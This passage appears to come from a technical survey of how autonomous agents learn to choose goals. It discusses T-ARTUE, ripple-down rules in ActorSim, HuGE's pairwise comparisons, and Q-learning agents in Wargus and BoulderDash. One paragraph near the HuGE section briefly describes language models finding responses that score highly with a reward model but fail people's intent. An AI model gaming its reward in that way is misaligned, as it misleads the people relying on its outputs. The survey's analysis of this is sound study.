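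T-ARTUE trained for 30 trials in each scenario, with randomly varied starting conditions, and Powell and colleagues repeated the training 10 times with different random seeds. Instead of using human experts, they wrote programs, called oracles, that answered every question and, in the main experiment, criticised every error. They defined optimal performance as that of ARTUE running under the same conditions with its expert-written principles.

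| | Sub Hunt | Iceberg |
|---|---|---|
| Trials before T-ARTUE held 90% of optimal performance | 5 | 15 |
| Average number of questions in 30 trials | 26.9 | 11.2 |
| Timing of the questions | Spread fairly evenly | 90% in the first 10 trials |

These results are impressive for so few answers. In Iceberg, the agent asked about one question per trial for the first ten trials and then about one more over the remaining twenty. Answering a dozen questions is little work compared with writing principles by hand. But "optimal" here means as good as ARTUE, so the experiment shows that the agent came close to matching a set of hand-written rules, not how good those rules were.

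Oddly, the agent learned faster in the scenario where it asked more questions, and it kept asking in Sub Hunt long after it was performing well. Powell and colleagues left the reason for future research. Perhaps submarines, mines and a ship in distress create more varied situations than a single storm does, so the best case often had a low score even when its goal was right. The agent would then be asking questions it could already answer correctly. If so, its rule for when to ask wastes some of the expert's time, in addition to missing cases like the distress call.

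The number of questions also understates the expert's work because it leaves out the criticism. In the main experiment, the oracle reviewed every trial and commented on every mistake. An expert who has to catch every error must keep watching even after the agent has stopped asking questions. Powell and colleagues conclude from the timing of the questions in Iceberg that T-ARTUE can soon manage on its own, but this is true only of its need to ask questions.

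The trials also tested a narrow form of learning. Training and testing used the same two scenarios, with the objects and conditions rearranged. A trial in Iceberg could put the storm or the sinking vessel somewhere new, but it would not include a kind of event the scenario's designers had left out. The experiment therefore supports the claim that T-ARTUE can learn which facts to ignore, but it provides little evidence about how the agent would respond to something unlike anything the oracle had taught it about.

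### What happened without criticism

Powell and colleagues then varied how attentive the oracle was. Each time the agent chose a wrong goal, the oracle noticed and criticised the choice with probability 0, 0.2, 0.6 or 1. The oracle still answered the agent's questions at every setting.

With less criticism, T-ARTUE took longer to reach the same level of performance, but its long-term performance did not suffer severely. With no criticism, it sometimes did not reach a high level at all and could fail catastrophically. Powell and colleagues attribute this to a wrong assumption early in training that the agent's questions could not correct.

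Powell and colleagues don't specify which assumption the agent's questions would fail to correct, but the algorithm makes it easy to construct an example. Suppose that on several calm days the expert confirms a rule that a ship carrying cargo should continue to its destination. The rule is right in every situation the agent has met so far. The weights in the delivery cases shift almost entirely to the presence of cargo, so these cases match nearly any moment of a voyage. When a distress call comes in, a delivery case might still score 0.95, and the agent would sail on with only a 5% chance of asking the expert.

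Even when the agent asks, one answer may not help. The agent stores a new case with the goal of giving aid, but all 50 facts in that case start with equal weight. At the next distress call, the vessels are somewhere else and few of those facts hold, so the delivery case is again the closest match. The agent needs at least three such cases before it can propose a rule about distress calls. If it asks at one distress call in twenty, it will need about 60 distress calls to collect three cases, but training lasts only 30 trials.

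Criticism breaks this loop because the expert intervenes when a choice is wrong, even if the agent was sure of it. Even occasional criticism helps a lot, because the expert gets another chance to notice an error each time the agent repeats it. If the expert notices an error with probability 0.2, the chance of catching a repeated error at least once is 67% after five repetitions and 89% after ten. With probability 0.6, it is 94% after three. Raising the probability from 0 to 0.2 lets the expert eventually catch an error that would otherwise go unnoticed forever, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.6 mostly lets the expert catch it sooner.

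Any learner that uses its own confidence to decide when to ask questions has the same problem. It collects answers mainly where it is already unsure, so its examples become less and less representative of the situations it meets, and it is least likely to learn about the mistakes it makes confidently. Later systems decide when to ask in other ways, but they also have difficulty recognising mistakes in situations that look familiar.

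### What a human expert would do differently

The oracles answered instantly, consistently and without error. A person would have to absorb 40 to 70 facts before answering, possibly during a fast-moving simulation, and then rate the goal's importance on a consistent scale. Early mistakes would do the most damage, because when the library contains only a few cases, the agent has few alternatives to a wrong answer and may reuse it many times before anyone objects.

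People may also be worse than oracles at judging proposed rules. They are tempted to confirm a rule that has worked in every situation so far, even if it includes an irrelevant condition such as the presence of cargo. The experiment could not measure how often a real officer would approve such a rule, or how training by two officers who disagreed about when to abandon a delivery would affect the agent.

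The oracle also missed errors at random, so every type of error was equally likely to be caught. This is unrealistic, because people notice some types of error more than others. An officer would almost certainly notice a ship sailing past a wreck, but might never notice that the helicopter's position had influenced a correct decision. An expert who caught 60% of errors overall might catch nearly all of the obvious ones and none of some subtler type. The agent would then get no criticism of those subtler errors, just as in the runs without criticism, where the worst failures occurred. The mild effect of reducing the oracle's attention to 0.6 or 0.2 is therefore poor evidence that an inattentive person would be an adequate critic.

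It is also unclear how much work the method saves. To build an oracle that always gives the right goal, somebody must first put the knowledge of how to choose it into a program. This is reasonable in an experiment that tests whether questions and corrections can pass that knowledge from teacher to learner. But the method is most useful when nobody has written the knowledge down. It then depends on people finding it easier to recognise the right goal in a particular situation than to state general principles in advance. This seems likely, especially for experienced officers, but experiments with oracles could not show it.

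### Questions when nobody is there to answer

Vattam and colleagues group T-ARTUE with EISBot as systems that learn goal knowledge from people. They consider both methods independent of any domain, so a designer could use T-ARTUE's questions to teach a different kind of vehicle without changing the learning algorithm. They also point out that neither system weighs internal needs against external goals. For example, an agent trained this way has no separate drive to conserve fuel that could compete with an expert's request to search for survivors.

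The importance levels have a related weakness. McKenney and Ruml object to ARTUE's fixed priorities because how much it takes to achieve a goal depends on the circumstances, and they argue that only a planner can estimate this properly. T-ARTUE gets its priorities from an expert's answers instead of prewritten rules, but each case still stores a single fixed level. An expert might rate a rescue highly when the wreck is two miles away. If distance ends up with little weight, the agent could retrieve that case, with its high rating, for a wreck it doesn't have the fuel to reach. The expert could add another case with a lower rating, but would first have to notice the problem.

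A more basic difficulty is that agents that choose their own goals are most useful when people are absent, while T-ARTUE needs an expert who is present and attentive. Aha describes goal reasoning as relevant where the operator is not always available, and notes that underwater vehicles may be out of contact for weeks. The conflict goes away if all the teaching takes place in a simulator before the vehicle leaves port. Criticism works well there because it comes after the mistake, and sinking a ship in a simulator does no real damage.

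Once the vehicle is at sea, however, the agent's questions may go unanswered. A low similarity score would still indicate that the agent has moved beyond what the expert taught it, but T-ARTUE's only response is to ask. Without a reply, it would have to act on its best match, however poor, or do nothing. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that the agent needs a lot of expert attention to perform well, and planned to improve how it generalises so that it could learn with less.

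## Learning goals from exception rules and pairwise comparisons

T-ARTUE's expert had to read dozens of facts, name a goal, rate its importance and keep watching for mistakes. People can also teach an agent through smaller judgements. A trainer can point to the one fact that distinguishes a new situation from an old one, and someone with no training can look at two pictures and say which is closer to the target.

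### Correcting one rule at a time

ActorSim is a toolkit from the US Naval Research Laboratory for building agents that reason about goals. In *Goal Lifecycle Networks for Robotics*, Roberts, Hiatt and colleagues used it to direct six rescue vehicles after a simulated earthquake. Programmers had written 71 strategies by hand for creating, assigning and dropping seven types of goal, and changing a strategy meant editing the toolkit's Java code.

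In *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (Brameld, Castro and colleagues, 2024), a trainer supplies the knowledge for selecting goals instead. Ripple-down rules began as a way for pathologists to teach a program to interpret blood tests. Each rule has a default answer and a list of exceptions, which can have their own exceptions.

At first, the rule about people returns no goal for anyone. Then a building partly collapses and buries a firefighter. The trainer pauses the simulation, selects the firefighter and replaces "no goal" with "unbury". The program lists what it has on record (a rescue agent, injured, buried), and the trainer marks "buried" as the reason. The rule is now:

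- No goal
  - except if the person is buried: unbury

The program also saves a copy of the firefighter's record from that moment, known as the cornerstone case. It becomes useful when the rule next gives a wrong answer. For example, a person's recorded health can be "dead", and the rule above sends a crew to dig out the dead as well as the living. Suppose the trainer objects to this while survivors are waiting. The program then shows the two cases side by side:

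| | Cornerstone case | New case |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Rescue agent | Civilian |
| Buried | Yes | Yes |
| Health | Injured | Dead |
| Right goal | Unbury | No goal |

Both people are buried, so that can't be the reason to treat them differently. The trainer picks health from the two remaining differences, and the program adds an exception to the exception:

- No goal
  - except if the person is buried: unbury
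    - except if the person is dead: no goal

The new line applies only to people for whom the rule would otherwise have returned "unbury", so it can't affect the rest of the rule. The firefighter's case also keeps its correct answer because the trainer has to choose a real difference, but this protects only that stored case. If the trainer had carelessly picked "civilian" instead of "dead", the firefighter would still get help and the program would accept the change, but crews would leave every buried civilian under the rubble. Compton, Preston and colleagues acknowledge in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* that a new rule can agree with the cornerstone case and still make other, previously correct answers wrong.

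T-ARTUE needed three similar cases before it could propose a rule, because its expert named the goal but not the reason. Here the trainer gives both, so one correction covers every buried person in the city. As with T-ARTUE's criticism, the trainer still has to notice the mistake, but not immediately, because the program can rewind the simulation to when it happened.

### Putting one goal before another

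An ambulance can rescue people or scout buildings, so ActorSim also needs priorities. A separate ripple-down rule takes two goals and returns whether the first should come before the second, with "no" as the default. When the trainer selects a rescue goal and a scouting goal and puts the rescue first, the program adds an exception that returns "yes" if the first goal is a rescue and the second is scouting. ActorSim can then interrupt a scouting ambulance and send it to a rescue.

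The trainer also put clearing roads and dousing fires ahead of scouting. No other priorities were needed, because each vehicle could do only one kind of urgent work: ambulances rescue people, police clear roads and fire trucks douse fires. This made the problem much easier than the cargo ship's.

The priority rule ranks goals only by type, so a rescue across the city comes before scouting the building next door. In the hand-written version that Roberts and colleagues describe, ambulances dug out buried rescue agents before civilians, because a freed agent can help others. The priority rule can't represent this order unless digging out an agent is its own type of goal.

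The rules for buildings have a less obvious problem. The trainer first taught the program to scout any unscouted building, and then to douse fires. The program tries the second rule only if the first doesn't apply, so if a crew sees flames in an unscouted building, the goal is still to scout it. Scouting has the lowest priority, so a fire truck could leave that building burning while it dealt with fires elsewhere. Each correction was sensible, but the trainer would have to consider them together to notice the problem.

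### Three simulated cities

Brameld and colleagues tested the system in the simulator for the RoboCup Rescue competition, in which ambulances, police and fire brigades respond to an earthquake. The trainer taught nine exceptions in a small test city, including the three priorities. In a simulated Kobe, the trainer added one more, to clear a blocked road if civilians were trapped on it. In a simulated Montreal, the trainer found no need to change anything.

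| | Test city | Kobe | Montreal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 5 | 200 | 100 |
| Rescue agents | 3 | 90 | 36 |
| Buildings | 37 | 757 | 927 |
| Roads | 58 | 1,602 | 3,059 |
| Goals created | 99 | 1,305 | 1,380 |
| Exceptions taught | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Ten short exceptions are very little knowledge for running a rescue operation across a whole city. Brameld and colleagues also suggest that the new method lets ActorSim manage at least ten times as many goals as before, but they did not run the hand-written version on the same maps, and the number of goals depends heavily on the size of the city. Every unscouted building gets a goal, so if all the buildings started out unscouted, scouting accounts for 757 of the goals in Kobe and 927 in Montreal.

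Montreal was also less new than its size suggests. The rules about people, buildings and roads use only six properties: whether a building has been scouted, how far a fire has advanced, whether a person is buried, whether a road is blocked, whether an agent has asked for it to be cleared, and whether civilians are trapped on it. These properties have the same few possible values in every city, and none of the rules uses distances or street layout. According to RoboCup's *Agent Simulation*, the competition's scenarios differ in the disaster area, the number of agents, the location of fires, collapses and blockages, and whether agents can communicate. Moving a fire or adding a hundred roads changes how often each rule applies, but it doesn't create situations the rules don't cover. The Montreal result is therefore good evidence that the rules work on a larger map, but weak evidence about how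 well they handle unfamiliar events.

Brameld and colleagues did not report how many civilians survived, although the competition scores this. RoboCup's 2013 rules, for example, counted civilians saved, injuries, damage to buildings and how quickly agents found the victims. Without such a score, the finding that the rules "worked" in Montreal means only that the trainer saw nothing to correct, and a trainer could easily miss a bad choice among 1,380 goals. The researchers also didn't measure the trainer's time or compare the taught rules with any other goal selector. The program took one to ten seconds to respond, but the competition skips an agent's turn after one second. The tests also assumed that radio messages always got through.

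### Warning about unfamiliar cases

A rule-based agent normally can't detect when a case is beyond what its trainer taught it. Compton and colleagues illustrate this with a medical program that concludes from laboratory results that a man is pregnant, because its rules don't include the fact that only women can be. They propose recording, for each rule, the range of values that every property has had in the cases that reached that rule. The program then warns the expert when a new case has a value outside that range, even if the rule doesn't mention that property.

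This check addresses a weakness in T-ARTUE, which ignores any new fact missing from its stored case. If no ship had ever received a distress call while the delivery rule applied, the first such call would trigger a warning. But this would work only if someone had thought to include an entry for distress calls in the record.

Compton and colleagues tested the method on 21,822 thyroid cases, with a program in place of the human expert. The method flagged 92% of the errors in these cases, 81% in chess endgames, and 72% in noughts and crosses. Most of the thyroid errors it missed involved familiar values in an unfamiliar combination, such as several slightly abnormal results that together changed the diagnosis. In an earlier trial with a human expert, the method caught every error but gave needless warnings in about 40% of cases. Brameld and colleagues did not include the method's warnings in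 their tests of ActorSim.

### Asking which state is closer

A trainer who writes exceptions has to know the right goal and the reason for it. HuGE (Human Guided Exploration), the method presented in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023), requires much less. A person sees two states that a robot has reached and clicks on the one closer to a given target, or on "I don't know".

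HuGE's target is fixed, and its goal selector chooses only the intermediate states from which the robot should explore next. With this method, the cargo ship could learn which positions bring it closer to port, but not when to give up on reaching port and rescue someone. Choosing intermediate states still matters because the robot, like Cago's, is unlikely to finish a long task by chance, and exploring everywhere would waste most of its time.

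The selector is a neural network that returns f(s, g), an estimate of the distance from state s to target g. If a person says that state a is closer than state b, the loss for that answer is

L = −log [ exp f(b, g) ÷ (exp f(a, g) + exp f(b, g)) ]

The part in square brackets is the probability that the network assigns to the person's answer, following the Bradley-Terry model of choice. If the network estimates a distance of 1 for a and 2 for b, it assigns a 73% probability to the answer "a is closer". The loss is 0.31 if the person gives that answer and 1.31 if the person says b is closer. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over all the answers, which lowers the estimated distance of states that people call closer.

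HuGE then picks a breadcrumb from all the states the robot has visited. It chooses state s with probability proportional to exp(−α f(s, g)), where α sets how strongly the network's estimates affect the choice. If three states have estimated distances of 1, 2 and 3 and α is 1, their chances are 67%, 24% and 9%. If α is 3, the nearest has a 95% chance, and if α is 0, all three are equally likely.

The robot goes to the chosen state, takes random actions for a while, and stores what happened. Any new states it finds can become breadcrumbs later. A separate policy learns how to reach goals by treating later states in each attempt as if they had been the goal. If the robot was trying to open a microwave and opened a cabinet by mistake, it now has an example of how to open a cabinet. EISBot also used later states as goals, but it relied on the assumption that the player had intended to reach them.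 HuGE relies only on the fact that the robot's actions led to them.

### Six tasks, 109 people and a frozen selector

Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on six simulated tasks: crossing four rooms, solving a maze, pushing a puck around walls, opening three things in a kitchen, stacking three blocks, and building a small castle from four pieces. In the main comparison, a program answered the questions using a distance formula written for each task. One alternative method turned the answers into a reward for the robot to maximise, and another used the formula as the reward. The table gives the average final distance from the target over four runs. The scales differ between tasks, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

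| Task | HuGE | Reward learned from comparisons | Formula as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Pushing a puck | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Building a castle | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

HuGE did far better on the multistage tasks, although the formula was an excellent reward in the maze. The alternatives also trained their policies with a different algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how each method used the answers.

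For the kitchen task, 109 people in 13 countries gave 2,678 answers. The researchers asked each person for about 30, which took less than two minutes on average. The robot learned better from these answers than from the program's answers or from 1,670 answers by four people. Torne and colleagues infer that a greater variety of people does no harm, which is plausible, but the larger group also gave 60% more answers. Starting from five demonstrations for each task, a real robot learned to pick up and place objects with 130 answers and to draw the letter U with 150.

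In the four rooms, the researchers also tried stopping the goal selector's training when the robot first entered a particular room. The robot still learned to reach the target, but it took longer the earlier they stopped. The selector's estimates provided some guidance beyond the rooms it had learned about, and random exploration got the robot the rest of the way. This is reassuring for a person who wants to stop answering questions. But the robot only had to track its position on a small map and choose among nine moves, so random actions had a good chance of finding the next doorway. In a kitchen full of objects, the same process could take far too long.

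### Why wrong answers do less harm

If the answers form the reward, a wrong answer changes what the robot is trying to do. Suppose people often say that a position beside the right-hand wall is close to the target, but the route to the target leads through a door on the left. A robot that maximises the learned reward may go to the wall and stay there, because every move away lowers the reward, and more training only makes it better at going to the wall.

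In HuGE, the same mistake makes the selector send the robot to the wall too often. The robot explores there, finds nothing useful, and learns an accurate route to the wall. This wastes time, but it doesn't teach the policy that the wall is the target. The selector still picks other breadcrumbs some of the time, and once the robot has found the target, the policy can learn how to get there from the path the robot actually took.

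Torne and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to the distances that the program used for its answers. With more noise, the robot took longer to succeed, but the final policy was just as accurate. In one test the selector came to favour three places, only one of which was the target, and the robot learned to reach all three. By contrast, *SENIOR* (2025) uses comparisons to learn a reward for robot tasks such as locking a door, and 10% wrong answers seriously reduced performance. The tasks and algorithms differed, but the result fits the explanation.

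HuGE protects less well against mistakes that many people share. Random errors partly cancel out, but a shared misconception can keep sending the robot to the same useless place. With a high α, the robot might almost never explore anywhere else. Torne and colleagues argue that the robot will still learn the right policy eventually, but this could take longer than anyone is willing to run a real robot. If someone specifies the wrong target, the robot will learn to reach it even if every comparison is accurate.

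Developers of language models use comparisons in the riskier way, as a source of reward. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the better one a higher score. The language model then learns to produce responses that score well. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, the reward model's loss again follows the Bradley-Terry model, so only the difference between two scores is meaningful, and a single score is not the probability that a response is correct. Reward models are often unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained strong models on preference labels from weaker ones, and found that the strong models could look successful on comparisons like those in training but fail on other preference datasets. In *ABC-Align* (2026), reward models trained on few labels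 picked the better response in 61% to 69% of pairs on an unfamiliar benchmark, where guessing would get 50%. Optimising for the reward model's score can make this worse, because the language model starts to produce responses unlike any that people compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how the language model can then find responses that score highly but fail to do what people wanted.

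## Learning which goal pays off with Q-learning

T-ARTUE and ActorSim learned from people who knew the right goal, and HuGE learned from people who could at least tell when a robot was getting closer to one. If the environment provides a score, an agent can learn which goals to choose without this help. It tries a goal, observes how the score changes, and becomes more or less likely to choose that goal in similar situations.

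Ulit Jaidee, Héctor Muñoz-Avila and David Aha built three agents of this kind between 2011 and 2013. All three use Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning Q-values by trial and error. The algorithm usually estimates the value of actions, but these agents also use it to estimate the value of goals.

### The update rule

Jaidee, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2011), in *Integrated Learning for Goal-Driven Autonomy*, introduced the first of the three, LGDA (Learning Goal-Driven Autonomy). LGDA chooses a new goal whenever it notices a discrepancy. It keeps a table with a value for each goal it could choose next, given its current goal and the discrepancy. After each choice, it updates one entry in the table:

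Q((g, d), g′) ← Q((g, d), g′) + α [ r + γ max Q((g′, d′), g″) − Q((g, d), g′) ]

- g is the goal the agent was pursuing when it noticed the discrepancy d.
- g′ is the goal it chose in response.
- r is the reward that followed, and d′ is the next discrepancy.
- max Q((g′, d′), g″) is the value of the best goal g″ that the agent could choose at that point, or zero if the task is over.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.
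- α, the learning rate, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how far the old estimate moves.

The part in square brackets is the agent's error, the difference between what the choice now seems to be worth and what the agent previously thought it was worth.

Suppose the cargo ship is delivering cargo when a distress call comes in. It can continue or attempt a rescue. As before, delivered cargo earns 10 points and a rescued crew earns 100. A few early rescue attempts went badly, so the agent's estimates are 8 for delivery and 4 for rescue. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9.

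The agent chooses delivery because it has the higher value. It earns 10 points and the voyage ends, so there is no later value to add:

8 + 0.5 × (10 + 0.9 × 0 − 8) = 9

On the next voyage, the agent gets the same distress call but tries the rescue, and saves the crew. It then has to choose another goal, and its best option is to resume the delivery, which it values at 6 in that situation:

4 + 0.5 × (100 + 0.9 × 6 − 4) = 54.7

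Rescue is now worth far more than delivery, so the agent will usually choose it at the next distress call.

An agent that always chose the goal with the highest value would never have attempted this rescue, because 9 is more than 4. LGDA therefore sometimes picks a goal at random. This method is called ε-greedy selection, where ε (epsilon) is the probability of a random pick.

The rule above discounts the future once per goal, however long the goal takes. *Option Discovery Using LLM-guided Semantic Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a version that accounts for time. A language model proposes subgoals for a robot before training, and the robot uses Q-learning to learn which to choose. If a subgoal takes τ steps, the update multiplies the value of whatever comes next by γ^τ instead of γ. With γ = 0.99, a 50-step rescue would reduce the value of the delivery that follows it by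 about 40%.

### LGDA and its five tactics

LGDA learns the value of its goals and what to expect from its actions. But someone has to give it a list of goals and a policy for pursuing each one.

*Case-Based Learning in Goal-Driven Autonomy Agents for Real-Time Strategy Combat Tasks*, by the same three researchers, tests LGDA in Wargus, a strategy game based on Warcraft II. Two armies fight with the units they start with. An army scores by killing enemy units, and the first to reach a set score wins. The state is ten numbers that count the footmen, archers, knights, mages and ballistae (giant crossbows) on each side. The reward is the change in the agent's score minus the enemy's.

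LGDA records how often each action in each state leads to each possible result, and expects the most common one. For an example with only two types of unit, suppose the agent has two of each, while the enemy has one of the first type and two of the second:

| | Own type 1 | Own type 2 | Enemy type 1 | Enemy type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Expected | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
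| Observed | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Match | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The agent expected to kill an enemy unit but lost one of its own instead. The bottom row shows this discrepancy, which LGDA uses together with the current goal to find the right entries in its table.

Recording only matches and mismatches keeps the table small, but it discards how far the result was from the expectation, and in which direction. If the agent expects to lose one footman, losing none and losing five produce the same mismatch, although they might require opposite responses. Jaidee and colleagues suggest recording the size of the difference in future. LGDA also skips the explanation step, so it can't respond differently to two causes of the same discrepancy.

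The five goals are tactics for choosing which enemy units to attack first. One is to start with the units that have the most hit points (the amount of damage a unit can take), and another is to start with those that have the longest range. In a third, the whole army attacks mages, then archers, knights, ballistae and footmen. The other two give each type of unit its own order of targets.

LGDA trained against opponents that used these same five tactics, then played against two other agents. One was Retaliate, a Q-learning agent without LGDA's goals. The paper *RETALIATE* originally applied this agent's algorithm to team tactics in first-person shooters. The other was a copy of LGDA that chose its goals at random. The table gives LGDA's average lead in points, with 95% confidence intervals.

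| Opponent | 8 units a side, first to 200 points | 32 units a side, first to 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliate | 14.3 ± 10.1 | 183.8 ± 49.9 |
| LGDA with random goals | 17.2 ± 19.1 | 88.1 ± 110.1 |

LGDA clearly beat Retaliate, but it started with five ready-made tactics, so its win is weak evidence that it learned to choose goals well. The random version is a fairer comparison because it had the same tactics, and LGDA's lead over it could be due to chance. Jaidee and colleagues explain that all five tactics were good, so a random choice was never bad. They also note that LGDA won the last nine games on the smaller map and the last seven on the larger one. This suggests that it was still improving, although winning streaks are easy to find after seeing the results.

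In *Integrated Learning for Goal-Driven Autonomy*, Jaidee and colleagues tested LGDA on simpler tasks and reported significant gains over versions with parts removed. The Wargus experiment shows that learning to choose among goals matters most when some of the options are bad. A cargo ship choosing between a rescue and a delivery faces a bad option much more often than an army choosing among five good tactics.

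### GRL and a policy for every goal

LGDA can't use a goal until someone supplies a policy for it. Its successor, GRL, learns the policies too. Jaidee, Muñoz-Avila and Aha designed GRL because Q-learning alone needed impractically many games to learn to win at complex strategy games (*Learning and Reusing Goal-Specific Policies for Goal-Driven Autonomy*, 2012).

GRL stores three kinds of case as it plays. One records what the agent expects, another records which goal to pursue when that expectation fails, and the third records which actions achieve that goal in a given state. When a goal becomes relevant again, GRL can reuse the stored actions instead of learning them again.

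This helps because a policy that defeats one opponent may lose to another. Suppose a plain Q-learning agent learns to hold off an early attack, then plays many games against an opponent that stays behind its walls. If the agent's state description doesn't distinguish the two opponents, the new games gradually overwrite what it learned. An agent with a separate policy for each goal can keep its defensive policy and return to it when the next attack begins.

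Jaidee and colleagues report that GRL outperformed both a leading GDA agent and a reinforcement learning agent in two real-time games. However, GRL could only play battles in which each side started with a fixed set of units and couldn't construct buildings or train reinforcements. A full strategy game has far more states and actions than GRL's single learner could handle.

### GDA-C and a learner for each type of unit

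*Case-Based Goal-Driven Coordination of Multiple Learning Agents* (Jaidee, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2013) uses almost all of the game Wargus. Each side now starts with one worker, a town hall and a nearby gold mine, and must build an economy and an army. The new agent, GDA-C, divides the work among 12 learners, one for each type of unit or building.

Each learner gets only the information its designers considered relevant. For example, the learner for barracks, which train soldiers, gets the supply of gold and food and the number of each type of soldier, and chooses what to train next. The learner for archers gets the number of footmen on each side, the number of enemy town halls and workers, and the number of enemy units that are stronger or weaker than its own footmen. It then either chooses a target to attack or waits.

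Dividing the work among learners saves a lot of memory. If each of n learners has t states and m actions, their tables have n × t × m entries in total. A single table covering every state and every action would have (n × t) × (n × m) entries. Separate tables therefore reduce the number of entries by a fraction of 1 − 1/n, or about 92% with 12 learners.

Jaidee and colleagues argue that if each learner finds its best policy, the 12 policies together will be the best for the whole army. This holds only if the best choice for one type of unit doesn't depend on what the others do. For example, if footmen succeed only when the archers attack with them, both learners could reasonably settle on staying at home.

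GDA-C coordinates its learners through a shared reward and a shared goal. The reward is the change in the balance of hit points, which is its own side's total minus the enemy's. At regular intervals, GDA-C checks whether this balance has got worse. If so, it lists the quantities that have fallen since the last check. This list is the discrepancy, because GDA-C expects its gold, units and other resources never to decrease. It then looks up the discrepancy in a table of goal values, chooses a new goal by ε-greedy selection, and retrieves a complete set of policies for its learners, which keep improving those policies as they play.

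Nobody has to list GDA-C's goals in advance, because when it stores a policy, it uses the last state the policy reached as the policy's goal. These states come from GDA-C's own games, whereas EISBot took its goals from later states in an expert's games.

An agent that chooses a new goal only when things get worse might never consider a rescue, because a distress call doesn't damage the cargo ship. *SUN* (2026), which describes an agent that chooses goals in order to explore, examines more closely when to change goals. An agent that keeps each goal until it reaches it can get stuck pursuing something unreachable, while one that reconsiders at every step may change goals so often during training that it acts almost at random. SUN's agent therefore tracks its estimate of the current goal's value from its current position. When actions have predictable results, the true value should never fall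 as the agent gets closer to the goal, so a drop means that either the goal is out of reach or the estimate was wrong. This test is better than GDA-C's at detecting failing goals, but it wouldn't prompt a rescue either, because the distress call doesn't make the port harder to reach.

### What goal selection added to GDA-C

To measure the effect of goal selection, Jaidee and colleagues compared GDA-C with CLASSQL, which has the same 12 learners and reward but never selects goals. The two systems differ only in goal selection, so this comparison isolates its effect better than the one between LGDA and Retaliate.

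Both agents trained against five scripted opponents. One built a balanced land army, one attacked early with cheap soldiers, and one researched advanced technology to attack with knights. The other two were the best entries in a student tournament. The researchers put a forest and walls between the two sides because otherwise the agents would have learned to win by attacking before either side had built much.

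Each agent then played against Wargus's built-in opponent, which was not one of the five and is a challenge for an average human player. Both agents beat it on small, medium and large maps, and GDA-C won more often on all three. This is some evidence that what they learned carried over to a new opponent, though the game and units were the same.

The results were less consistent when GDA-C played CLASSQL directly. On the small map, CLASSQL did better at first, and GDA-C moved ahead only after about 110 rounds of training. GDA-C quickly took the lead on the medium map. On the large map, CLASSQL won more often, and further training did not change the trend.

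Jaidee and colleagues suspect that CLASSQL had found a very good policy for the large map, perhaps the best possible one, while GDA-C kept switching to worse policies. Switching also gives each policy less practice, since the learners improve only the policies currently in use. Jaidee and colleagues suggest that GDA-C should stop changing goals at some point, but do not say how it would recognise that point. The large-map result shows that an agent that can change its goals will not always do better than one that can't.

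### A network that predicts the length of the whole plan

The tables in LGDA and GDA-C store a separate value for each combination of goal, discrepancy and next goal, so experience with one combination doesn't help the agent estimate the value of another. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can estimate values for combinations that didn't occur in training, though not always reliably.

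*Goal Reasoning by Selecting Subgoals with Deep Q-Learning* (Núñez-Molina, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) combines such a network with a conventional planner. In its version of the game BoulderDash, the player has to collect nine gems and then reach the exit in as few moves as possible. A level may contain 23 gems, which gives almost 300 billion ways to choose nine of them in order. The planner can easily find a route to any one gem but has difficulty finding a good route through the whole level. The network therefore chooses the next gem, and the planner finds a route to it.

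The network receives a map of the level with one candidate gem marked and predicts how many actions the player will need to reach that gem and then complete the level. The agent repeats this for every available gem and chooses the one with the lowest prediction. Suppose one gem is four actions away but in a corner, and the network predicts a total of 64 actions. Another is ten actions away but close to several other gems, and the predicted total is 55. The agent goes to the second gem.

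During training, the planner can count the moves to the next gem, but nobody knows the length of the best route after that. The network uses its own predictions to fill the gap. If s is the current state, g the chosen subgoal and s′ the state after reaching it, the training target is

target = (moves from s to g) + min Q(s′, g′)

where the minimum covers all the subgoals g′ available from s′. This is the earlier update with costs in place of rewards, so the agent looks for the lowest value instead of the highest, and γ is 1. Training reduces the squared difference between Q(s, g) and the target. To discourage bad choices, the researchers counted an unreachable or fatal subgoal as 100 moves. They counted reaching the exit as −100, so that the agent would leave as soon as it could.

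The training data came from an agent that chose its subgoals at random, so the method needed no expert play, though it did require a planner that already had the rules of the game.

### Performance on new levels

Núñez-Molina and colleagues tested the method on three games. In IceAndFire, the player has to collect all ten coins and needs special boots to cross ice and fire. In Catapults, the player steps on catapults to fly across the level, and a wrong choice can land the player in water or leave no way out. For testing, the researchers used five levels that came with each game and four harder ones they made themselves. None of these levels appeared in training.

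| | BoulderDash | IceAndFire | Catapults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Success rate, learned choice | 100% | 100% | 16% |
| Success rate, random choice | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Total moves on nine test levels, learned choice | 846 | 1,137 | – |
| Total moves on nine test levels, random choice | 1,923 | 1,238 | – |
| Test levels the planner solved alone in an hour | 7 | 9 | 7 |

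The BoulderDash results are strong evidence that the network learned something general about which gems to collect. On levels outside its training set, it needed fewer than half as many moves as choosing gems at random. It took less than two seconds per level, while the planner alone failed to solve two of the hard levels in an hour and took one to 12 minutes on the other two. Where the planner found a solution, the network's routes were about 23% longer on average.

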